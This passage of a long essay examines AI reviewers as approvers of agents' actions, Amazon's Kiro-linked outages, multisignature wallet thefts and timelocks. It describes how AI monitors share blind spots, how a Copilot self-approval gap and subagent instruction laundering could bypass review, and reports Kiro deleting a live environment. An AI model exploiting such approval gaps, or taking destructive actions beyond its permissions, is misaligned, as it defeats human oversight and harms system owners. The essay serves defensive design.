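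Copilot skips some files, including those that list the packages a program depends on. If the engineer in the invoicing example had submitted her installation as a pull request, Copilot would not have reviewed the file naming the malicious package.

GitHub announced the option without any accuracy figures, and no one outside the company seems to have published a test of Copilot's approvals. GitHub still advises users in its documentation to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, so a company that lets Copilot give the only required approval is going against that advice.

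### Do the maker and checker fail in the same cases?

A checker that catches 90% of mistakes in general may catch far fewer of the mistakes typical of the agent it checks. Researchers usually study this in language models by looking at correlated errors, which are errors that two models make together more often than they would by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so a rate well above that suggests a shared cause. Goel et al. (2025) use a related measure that also accounts for the probability each model gave to every option. An approval has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong about an action always agree. The relevant measure for approvals is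 how often both models are wrong about the same action, which is s in the earlier formula.

Copies of one model seem to have a lot of errors in common. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. If n forecasters have an error correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging

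n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and two copies about 1.2. A group of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Using different developers' models may not remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which automatically raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. The models are also old, and some may have seen the answers in training.

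*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that even a fair measure of agreement between models can make hard cases look like shared weaknesses. If two models are each right in 80% of cases, chance alone would make them agree in 68%. Suppose instead that both models are always right on the easy half of the cases, and each is independently right in 60% of the rest. They still average 80% but agree in 76% of cases. The difference matters to a company choosing a checker because a second model may catch errors caused by something particular to the agent's model, but will probably also fail on cases that are simply hard.

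Forecasting is also very different from approving actions. There is less evidence on models that review work by models from the same family, but it is more relevant. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, studied a Codex reviewer that ran on the same underlying model as the agent writing the code. The reviewer found known bugs more often in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Pull request authors changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The gap is small and may reflect different kinds of code, but it is in the direction one would expect from a shared blind spot.

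Anthropic's 17% miss rate is a clearer example. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer, which also runs on a Claude model, read the phrase the same way. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first independent evaluation of auto mode, which used 128 test prompts built around this weakness. In each prompt, the user's aim is clear, but the target, the possible damage or the risk is not.

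The 89% figure doesn't account for shared blind spots, because researchers measured it on clearly dangerous commands they had inserted, not on the agent's own misjudgements. If d is 89% and eight of the 50-agent company's 8,000 daily actions are harmful, an average of 0.9 harmful actions get through each day when the reviewer shares none of the agent's blind spots. That rises to 1.6 if the reviewer shares 10% of them and 3.0 if it shares 30%.

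Even 30% is much better than the 6.9 that would get past people who caught only 13.6%. The automated reviewer stays ahead of them until s reaches about 0.85. It has much less margin against careful people with good information. Volunteers who saw the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, and the automated reviewer would fall behind them once s passed 0.15. These people judged different cases from the ones Anthropic used, so the thresholds are only rough. But the thresholds suggest that the case for an AI checker depends as much on who would otherwise be checking as on the AI.

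### Four possible checkers

Running the same model in a fresh session is the cheapest option. A new session has not spent hours on the task, so it may notice something the agent lost track of, and it is safer from prompt injection if it never reads the outside material. Repeating the review adds little, because the model usually gives the same verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tested Claude models on plausible but wrong code, estimated from twenty repeats that Opus 5.5 changes its verdict less than about 16% of the time. A fresh session also offers little protection against misalignment, because it runs on the same weights.

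Another developer's model is better suited to catching misalignment and errors peculiar to one model. It may also fail in different ways from the agent, since the Trajectory Labs attacks worked much better against GPT-5.6 Sol than against Claude. But nobody seems to have shown how much it improves approvals. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) is a pilot with 20 pairs of coding tasks, and it measures what reviewers found, not whether the software improved. It also warns that the software running the reviews could count a cancelled review as a completed one, leaving a project with an approval on record that no reviewer gave.

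A different model also won't know what the project's owners want. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI coding products as reviewers of the instruction files that developers write for agents. OpenCode and Claude raised only 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that human reviewers did, and Codex did worse. In one project, the author had decided to focus on one version of Python and leave out graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite of both. The percentages don't count any valid problems that only the AI found, but they are low enough to suggest that judging whether a change suits a project is a very different skill from detecting a dangerous command.

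A fixed rule outside any model is the best defence against a theft or sabotage that someone can describe in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a network policy that blocks the company's agents from certain websites whatever their reason, and settings that users cannot override. As with Jing's policy gate, no argument or hidden instruction changes the outcome. Fixed rules work poorly when a restriction depends on meaning. Developers often write security rules for Claude Code in ordinary language, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates with an automated classifier that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Human labels suggest that the true share is much lower. No permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because it checks the command, not the file's contents.

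A person is the most useful checker when the evidence lies outside the computer. A person can ask an employee why he needs a new supplier, or ask a user what "clean up" meant. If a dishonest employee's documents all match, an AI reviewer that reads only those documents has no reason to refuse the request. But a person can check only a few cases this way.

| Checker | Threat it suits best | Where it is weakest |
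|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | Slips during a long task; injected text that the reviewer does not read | Misalignment, and wording that the model habitually misreads |
| Another developer's model | Errors or unintended aims peculiar to one model | Hard cases, and what the owner wants |
| Fixed rule | Theft, sabotage and oversized payments that the rule can describe | Anything that depends on meaning |
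| Person | Fraud by an employee, and unclear requests | Large numbers of routine requests |

Current products do not send people the cases they need to check an AI reviewer. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user heard about three of the seven refused actions and none of the 713 approved ones. Auto mode also calls a person after repeated refusals. Someone who sees only refusals can correct a false alarm but cannot catch a dangerous action that the reviewer allowed. A company could instead use a fixed rule to send a person every payment to a new supplier, every payment above a set amount and every deletion of customer data, whether or not the AI reviewer approved it.

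### When agents approve one another

Some software teams already use one agent to write a change, another to review it and a third to decide whether to approve it. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that the third agent refused a change even though the second had found no problems. The third agent rated the change low-risk but could not find the review comment that its policy required, so a fixed condition held up a change that neither agent had objected to.

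An instruction can also gain authority as it passes between agents. When Claude Code's main agent gives part of its work to a subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's session where a user's message would. A reviewer looking only at that session would conclude that the user had authorised the work. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, and can block it. When the subagent finishes, auto mode reviews its history in case an injection has taken it over, but at that point it only adds a warning to the results. The agents in the Hugging Face breach had no such check, and one of them took a message from another as permission to attack.

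GitHub's rule that people can't approve changes they asked Copilot to make may have a similar gap. In August 2026, GitHub extended Copilot's full review to pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. Its descriptions of the September option mention no exception for these pull requests. If there is no exception, a developer on a project that turned the option on and required one approval could request a change from Copilot, get Copilot's approval and merge it without a second person.

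A dishonest developer might even be able to change Copilot's review instructions in the same pull request that needs its approval. Copilot reads those instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that teams can test new instructions before adopting them. GitHub does not report anyone abusing this, and Copilot might flag the change.

If a company rewards its reviewing agents for fast approvals, they could drift into accepting work unread, like the agents that Luo and colleagues studied, even if no one intends it. This risk is lower for reviewers that can refuse an action but not give the final approval. If such a reviewer fails, the company's fixed rules and human approver still protect it. If the reviewer works, it stops some dangerous actions that the rules and the approver would have missed, but it also makes perhaps 32 needless refusals a day in the 50-agent company.

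## What did Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 show about second approvals?

Fixed rules and a human approver can back up an AI reviewer only if an agent cannot bypass them. At Amazon, two people normally had to approve a change by Kiro, the company's coding agent. In December 2025, according to employees, Kiro changed a live system without the usual second approval, and a service for Amazon's cloud customers went down.

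### Kiro and the December outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. GeekWire, a technology news site, summarised their account. Engineers at Amazon Web Services had let Kiro make changes to a system, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the system ran on. The outage lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening.

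Kiro could skip the second approval because it had its operator's permissions. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, a human error had made those permissions broader than expected.

Amazon publicly rejected the report. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the effect extremely limited, saying that only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, had failed, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, another technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting.

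Amazon also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use). The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. Also, if a colleague approves access once and the agent then takes 40 actions with it, nobody has reviewed those actions.

Employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been involved in another recent disruption. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identifies the tool as Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

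### Four severe incidents in a week

On Thursday 5 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website could not check out, open their account information or see prices for about six hours. It was one of four severe incidents in a week, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon apologised and attributed the problem to a release of new code, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's warning as Amazon probes AI-linked outages*.

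Three days earlier, some shoppers had seen the wrong delivery times. Business Insider, which saw internal documents, reported that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in this incident and that staff had linked it to an AI tool. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the 5 March outage, which staff attributed to a change that one operator had made outside the formal process. On these figures, the 5 March outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents, and the change that staff described could have been made without an AI tool.

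Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, made the weekly meeting on 10 March mandatory, though it is usually optional. A document prepared for it listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting.

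### Two reviewers for 335 systems

Treadwell told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers and include ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

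Amazon has not published how many changes the rule covered. If each of the 335 systems received three changes a day and an additional reviewer spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take 335 hours a day, or about 56 people reviewing for six hours each. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $1.8 million over 90 days. Preventing one outage like that of 5 March would cover that cost if Amazon earned at least 29 cents on each order it would otherwise have lost. This estimate leaves out the cost of slower releases, which could be larger, and the shoppers who would have come back the next day. Still, it suggests that a second reviewer can be worthwhile for 335 critical systems, even if requiring one for every change at the company would be wasteful.

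Amazon also meant the second reviewer to be temporary. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Treadwell as promising more durable safeguards, both "deterministic and agentic", meaning fixed rules and AI checkers.

### Amazon's reply to the March reports

Amazon published another rebuttal in March. It said that the meeting had reviewed several unrelated outages from a single week, and that none involved AI-written code or Amazon Web Services. It said only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It said it had since updated its internal guidance, but denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

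Much of this is compatible with the leaked documents. Amazon's "only one" refers to one week's outages, while the document described a pattern over several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer makes it by hand on an AI tool's advice.

Amazon also denies a Financial Times report, cited in Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. But the 90-day rule, as reported, depended on which system an engineer was changing, not on whether the engineer had used AI. Amazon's denial could therefore be true even if the company required two reviewers for AI-assisted changes to ordering and payments.

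### What the two sides still dispute

In both cases, Amazon and its critics disagree about whether AI was a cause. They agree that an engineer's permissions were too broad in the December case. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

The faulty role explains why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why Kiro chose to delete anything. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first or done exactly what Kiro did. Outsiders cannot tell, because Amazon has not published what was wrong with the system or what instructions Kiro had.

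Amazon's claim is weaker for the March incident. Amazon itself says the engineer relied on bad advice from an AI tool, so AI was at least part of what led to it. Someone who had opened the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's age, which a tool can leave out when it turns the page into a direct answer.

Amazon sells Kiro and Q to other companies, so it has a reason to blame something other than its AI tools. The employees who spoke to reporters may have had grievances. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and engineers told the Financial Times that they had more urgent incidents to handle as a result, which Amazon disputes. The documents are better evidence than either side's public statements because staff wrote them for internal use. But they were early assessments, and whoever removed the reference to AI may have been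 correcting a mistake.

### Could a second reviewer have stopped these changes?

The reported failure in December and on 5 March was that one person's authority was enough to make the change. If so, the outages provide little evidence of how well reviewers judge changes, because these changes could go ahead without asking the person who should have given the second approval.

The US Air Force's standard treats the opportunity to tamper as a violation in itself. By that standard, the December failure began when someone set up the role wrongly, before Kiro deleted anything. Amazon could have found that fault before any agent used the role, by checking which roles could change the live system without a second approval.

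The authorisation that Kiro requests by default does not provide a second approval either. The engineer either approved the deletion or, as the senior employee's remark suggests, was running Kiro without prompts. In both cases, the only possible approver was the engineer who had given Kiro the task. GitHub avoids this problem by not counting an approval of Copilot's work from the person who requested it.

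A second reviewer would not have helped with a change that bypassed review altogether. The control has to apply where the change takes effect, as it does in Amazon Web Services' release pipeline. But a pipeline protects a system only if engineers and their agents have no other way to change that system. An AI agent therefore needs its own role, with fewer permissions than its operator has, so that it cannot complete a sensitive change even when the operator could.

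A second reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the change based on the outdated wiki. Someone who had recently worked on that system might have recognised the advice as old. But a reviewer who checked the change against the same wiki, or asked the same AI tool, would probably have found nothing wrong. Correcting the wiki removes this shared source of error more reliably than adding a reviewer does. Amazon has not said whether anyone reviewed the change before it took effect, so this could be a failure of review or another case with no review.

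*Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, treats the March outages as a warning about using AI in production. That is fair for the wiki incident, but the outage that lost the most orders seems to be a much older kind of failure, in which one person with enough access skipped the approval process. AI agents make this failure more likely because they inherit their operators' access and use it more often. An engineer with too much access may go months without doing anything that exposes the mistake, while an agent looking for a way to finish its task may do something dangerous with that access on its first day.

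These outages cannot show whether human review of agents' changes works. They resulted from changes that got through, and Amazon has not published how many bad changes its reviewers stopped. No public account describes a colleague examining an agent's change and wrongly approving it, which is the failure that Anthropic measured and that Amazon's Eric Brandwine expects. Approval was also not the only control that could have limited the damage. Amazon admitted that a user error spread too far, which is partly a containment problem, and staged rollouts are meant to contain errors.

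### After the 90 days

If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended around 8 June. Amazon does not seem to have announced whether it let the two-reviewer rule lapse, extended it or made it permanent. It has also published no count of outages before and during the reset. Even a large fall in outages would be hard to attribute to the second reviewer, because engineers also had to document their changes and knew senior managers were watching.

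In May, it emerged that some employees were using AI unnecessarily to raise their internal usage scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. They reportedly did this with MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code. The report does not connect MeshClaw to any outage, but employees who invent work for an agent may create more for colleagues to review.

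In October, Amazon's senior engineers revised the guideline that describes a software engineer's job. Terkowitz (2026) published their memo to staff in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They wrote that Amazon should judge engineers by long-term outcomes, not by how much AI they use. They called measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could do harm, although they found that these measures correlate well with results for now.

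The warning applies to second approvals because an engineer whose manager counts reviews does best by approving quickly, and requiring two reviews of every change gives that engineer twice as many chances to do so.

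## What do multisignature wallets and timelocks show about automated transactions?

At Amazon, one operator's access was reportedly enough to change a live system without a second approval. A multisignature wallet, by contrast, is a cryptocurrency account that moves funds only when a set number of key holders sign. The program that holds the money enforces the rule, so no manager can waive it. Thieves still took about $1.5 billion from one such wallet in February 2025, using genuine signatures from the people who controlled it.

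### A 3-of-5 wallet

Suppose a company keeps its cryptocurrency in a wallet with five owners, any three of whom can approve a payment. Each owner has a private key, a secret number that produces signatures nobody else can forge, and usually keeps it on a separate device called a hardware wallet. The shared wallet is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers).

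To pay a supplier, one owner drafts a transaction with a recipient, an amount and a serial number. Software computes a fingerprint of these details, and each owner who agrees signs it. Once three have signed, someone submits the signatures. The contract recomputes the fingerprint, checks that three different owners signed it, sends the money and moves on to the next serial number, so the same signatures cannot release a second payment.

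If a multisignature wallet requires three of five keys, for example, a thief who steals two cannot move the money, and the company can lose two and still pay its bills. The ledger keeps a public record of every approval. This falls short of ideal dual control because the contract only counts signatures and cannot check whether the signers are independent of one another or understood what they signed.

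Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, lost about $620 million in March 2022 because its signers were less independent than they looked. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended, but nobody revoked the permission, so thieves who broke into Sky Mavis could produce all five signatures. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

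### Several signers, one deception

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, required signatures from three of 11 people, according to QuillAudits' *Yet Again?* (2024). In September 2024, someone posing as a former contractor sent its engineers a PDF containing malware, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. On 16 October, three developers with infected computers signed what they thought was a routine change to the service's settings. Their screens showed that change, but the malware sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets, and signing it gave the thieves control of Radiant's lending pools.

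The thieves needed three people to sign the wrong transaction without becoming suspicious. Halborn, a security company, explains that transactions sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so an error message after signing did not worry anyone. Radiant's staff had also simulated the transaction in advance and found nothing wrong. But they approved the version on their hardware wallets by blind signing, meaning they could not read its real content. For anything more complicated than a simple payment, a hardware wallet's small screen may show only a fingerprint or a string of code.

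Radiant and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit both used wallet software from a company called Safe. According to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, the Bybit attackers compromised a Safe developer's machine and planted code in the web page through which customers sign. They did not need to infect the signers' computers. All of Bybit's signers used this page, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

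On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff set out to move funds from an offline wallet to one they used more often. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said every signer saw the correct address. But the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves controlled. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that code planted in Safe's web page disappeared two minutes after the theft. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM says the signers did not verify the full transaction details on their hardware devices.

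If each of three signers is deceived independently 5% of the time, all three approve a bad transaction in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

of cases, or one in 8,000. If one faulty display deceives all three at once, the figure is 5%, or one in 20. Most companies probably fall between these extremes.

After the theft, Radiant replaced its 3-of-11 rule with one requiring four of seven signers, CryptoSlate reports. Thieves would then have fewer people to target and would need to deceive more of them. If each signer's computer independently had a 5% chance of infection, the chance that thieves controlled enough of them would fall from about 1.5% to 0.02%. But the change would not protect against a false page like the one at Bybit.

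Signers can share other software besides the screen on which they review transactions. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, lost $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* relays the company's explanation that a flaw in a networking library let an attacker run code on validators' machines and extract their shares of the keys. Chainflip's own system never requested the signatures that moved the money.

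None of this shows that multisignature wallets are worse than ordinary ones, because successful thefts from them are public, while few people hear about a thief who stole one key and couldn't use it. The attackers also spent weeks on Radiant, which suggests the three-signature rule was an obstacle.

### Checking what a signature covers

Safe denied that its software was at fault in the Radiant theft and blamed blind signing. Whoever was responsible, Radiant's signers needed to learn the transaction's real content from a source the attackers did not control.

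One response is to make transactions readable. Bybit's stolen wallet ran on the Ethereum blockchain, where a proposed standard, ERC-7730, lets developers publish a file that tells wallets how to display each function of their contract. A signer might then see "Send 500 dollars to this address" instead of a string of code. The proposal helps only if the wallet supports it and the file is accurate. Signers still cannot read a transaction that has no such file, but if readable transactions were the norm, an unreadable one would be a reason to stop.

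Signers can also check a transaction on a separate device. *How To Verify Safe Multi-Sig Wallet Signatures* (Collins, 2025) presents a tool that computes the fingerprint of a proposed transaction, which a signer can compare with the one on the hardware wallet. If the two differ, someone has changed the transaction. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* concludes that decoding Radiant's transaction on a clean second device would have revealed the transfer of ownership.

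Safe also recommends that signers use devices from different manufacturers, according to Coinlive, which would make a fault in one brand less likely to deceive all of them. In *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, White describes thefts from more than 300 hardware wallets that seem to have come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who took some of them apart found an extra chip and antenna for sending the owners' secret keys to the thief. If five signers had all bought their devices from that reseller, the same tampering could have exposed all five keys.

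Readable displays should work better for approving AI agents' payments than for approving their commands. A payment's recipient, amount and currency fit on a small screen, but an engineer approving a setup script may need to read many files to learn its effects. The signer also has to read the display, and most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands that were in plain view.

### Approval of exact content, once

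A wallet signature covers one exact transaction and works once, but approvals of agents' actions often have neither property. In the September 2026 preprint on privileged agents, Jing measures how much a system gains by adding these two properties. The tests included 31 cases in which an attacker changed a file after its approval, or forged, reused or otherwise misapplied an approval. The system blocked 19 without a final check of the file's bytes and 28 with it. In a separate test that ran real files, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy before Jing added the check, and none ran afterwards.

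An early version also sometimes let an agent reuse an old approval. It blocked 77.8% of such attempts, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The fault was hard to see because a reused approval looked like an ordinary one in the results. Jing found it by rerunning an action with an approval the agent had already used. Jing also found three other implementation faults by running tests, and none by reviewing the design.

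The results come from one researcher's tests on one Windows computer, and the overall attack success rate of 7.7% relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five succeeded, almost the same rate. But these were not the five that the simulation had predicted, and one deleted a file on another drive without warning. Before Jing added a lock, the system's log also lost about 31% of its entries when eight programs wrote to it at once.

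Tying approval to exact bytes would not have protected Radiant or Bybit, because their contracts executed exactly what the signers had signed. The signers were deceived earlier, when their screens showed something different from what they were signing. For an agent's payment, a company would need a display that reliably shows what is being approved, as well as a check that nobody changed the payment after approval.

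It may also need a time limit. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could authorise changes. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that a signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce keeps the transaction valid until someone submits or cancels it.

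The thieves got two council members to sign misleading requests. On 27 March, Drift changed the council's membership, which invalidated the signatures, but by 30 March the thieves had new ones. They waited until Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal on 1 April, then submitted the signed transactions about a minute later and became the exchange's administrators.

They had already created a token and traded it with themselves to give it a price of about $1. As administrators, they made Drift accept the token as collateral, inflated its price, raised the withdrawal limits and took out real assets against the token. The 31 withdrawals took about 12 minutes. Drift blamed a North Korean group that investigators had also linked to the Radiant theft, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*.

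Each of Drift's signatures worked once, for exactly what the member had signed. If the signatures had expired after an hour, the thieves would have had to deceive two people shortly before the theft. Approvals of an agent's actions also need a time limit because the files or systems they affect can change after approval. If a person approves the deletion of a folder in the morning and the agent deletes it in the evening, the command is the same, but the folder may contain a day's new work.

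### What a timelock adds

A timelock is an enforced delay between the approval of a transaction and its execution. Suppose the company with the 3-of-5 wallet adds a 48-hour timelock. When three owners have signed a transaction, the contract puts it in a public queue and records the earliest time it can run. For 48 hours, nobody can execute the transaction, but anyone can read it and the owners can cancel it. After that, someone can execute it exactly as queued. Many timelocks also discard a transaction if nobody executes it within a further period.

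Drift had no timelock at the time of the theft. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) says the 27 March council change removed the delay, while BlockSec says only that the delay was zero when the theft occurred. With a 48-hour timelock, the change of administrator would have been public for two days before it took effect.

The delay helps only if someone is watching. If the people monitoring a queue have a 5% chance of noticing a bad transaction in any hour, the chance that they notice it within t hours is

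1 − 0.95^t.

If an attack has a 5% chance of being noticed each hour, the chance of catching it is about 91% over 48 hours, but only 1% over the 12 minutes that Drift's withdrawals took. The 5% is invented and may be too high, because Drift's thieves spent three weeks preparing on a public blockchain and Ronin's theft went unnoticed for more than 48 hours.

A timelock also delays repairs. In September 2021, users of the lending service Compound voted for an update with a bug that let some people claim far too many reward tokens. The faulty contract held roughly $80 million to $90 million in tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch the rewards off and that any change had to go through a seven-day process, made up of two days before voting, three days of voting and a two-day timelock. While Compound waited for a fix, someone triggered a routine transfer that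 added about $68 million in tokens to the contract.

The faulty update had gone through the same seven-day delay without anyone catching the bug, so the delay failed to stop the mistake and then prolonged it. Compound could have avoided some of the losses if a few trusted people had been able to pause the rewards immediately, while the update itself still took a week. Those people could have disrupted the service with needless pauses, but they could not have taken its money.

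The same controls would have helped some victims much more than others.

| Theft | A separate, readable display | A 48-hour timelock |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | No help, because the thieves produced the signatures themselves | Probably no help, because nobody noticed for six days |
| Radiant, 2024 | Would have shown the transfer of control | Useful if someone read the queue on an uninfected computer |
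| Bybit, 2025 | Would have shown a change to the wallet's program | Useful if someone read the queue without relying on Safe's page |
| Drift, 2026 | Would have helped if the signers understood the change of administrator | Would have given Drift two days to cancel it |

An agent that had to wait 48 hours before every step would be too slow to be useful. A timelock suits rare, irreversible actions, such as a first payment to a new supplier or the permanent deletion of data. If eight of the 50-agent company's 8,000 daily actions were payments to new suppliers, a 48-hour timelock would keep about 16 waiting at any time. One person could read them all in about half an hour.

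### Giving a program its own key

Cryptocurrency exchanges already let programs approve most payments, because customers expect withdrawals within minutes. In *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, Donnelly (2026) explains that exchanges keep funds in internet-connected "hot wallets", which can pay without any person's approval. One Binance hot wallet has processed more than 31 million transactions, more than any group of signers could have read.

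On 24 September 2026, thieves stole $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget. According to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea named as primary suspect in $387 million Bitget crypto hack* (2026), they forged transfer approvals in the system that processes withdrawals, which then authorised the payments. Bitget's chief executive said the private keys remained safe. Five weeks later, Binance lost about $6.3 billion, most of it within about 20 minutes. Donnelly reports that nobody stole Binance's keys either, and that its own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote.

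The details of the Binance theft are less certain. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* that the company first pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, then said it had found "additional points of breach". CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) says that, according to Binance, the hackers used a fake job interview and an internal AI tool to reach its systems. Their use of that tool does not mean that an AI agent approved any of the payments.

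An AI agent with its own key could fail in much the same way as these signing systems. If a prompt injection causes it to pay an attacker, the key stays secret and the signature is valid. The wallet therefore needs limits that the agent cannot change, as well as a secure key.

The owners of a Safe multisignature wallet can add a module called Zodiac Roles, which lets a particular address or program act with one signature within permissions they choose. A badly configured module can undo the wallet's protection. On 16 November 2026, someone took $6.45 million from a Safe wallet through this module without needing any of the owners' other signatures. An analyst cited by CoinGape thinks either a key was compromised or the permissions were wrong.

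Stripe's guide *Security in crypto* recommends spending limits, limits on the rate of payments, lists of approved recipients, and human approval for large or unusual transfers. These rules do not require anyone to judge each payment, and a cap on losses holds even when every payment looks legitimate. But a company has to set the cap for all its agents together. If 50 agents can each spend $1,000 a day, one hidden instruction that reaches them all could cost the company $50,000 a day without breaking any agent's limit. If the company took six days to notice, as happened with the Ronin theft, it would lose $300,000. A shared limit of $10,000 a day would cap the loss at $60,000.

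A list of approved recipients would make the theft harder still, if the agents cannot add to it. The company could let agents pay listed suppliers immediately, up to the shared limit, and require three owners' signatures and a 48-hour wait to add a supplier or raise the limit. An attacker who took over the agents could still make them overpay a genuine supplier, but would have to deceive three people and then go unnoticed for two days before receiving any money directly.

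## How did financial markets control trading programs no one could check order by order?

Stockbrokers have had to put automatic limits on their trading programs for more than a decade. In algorithmic trading, a program decides details of an order such as when to buy, at what price and in what quantity. The program is the maker, and it works too fast for a person to check each order. Professional trading without such programs is now an exception, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

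American and European regulators accepted that nobody could approve each order, so they required firms to control which programs run, limit what the programs can do, and monitor them. In 2012, an American broker showed what can happen without those controls.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

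Knight's router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent it to exchanges as a series of smaller "child" orders. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

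In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

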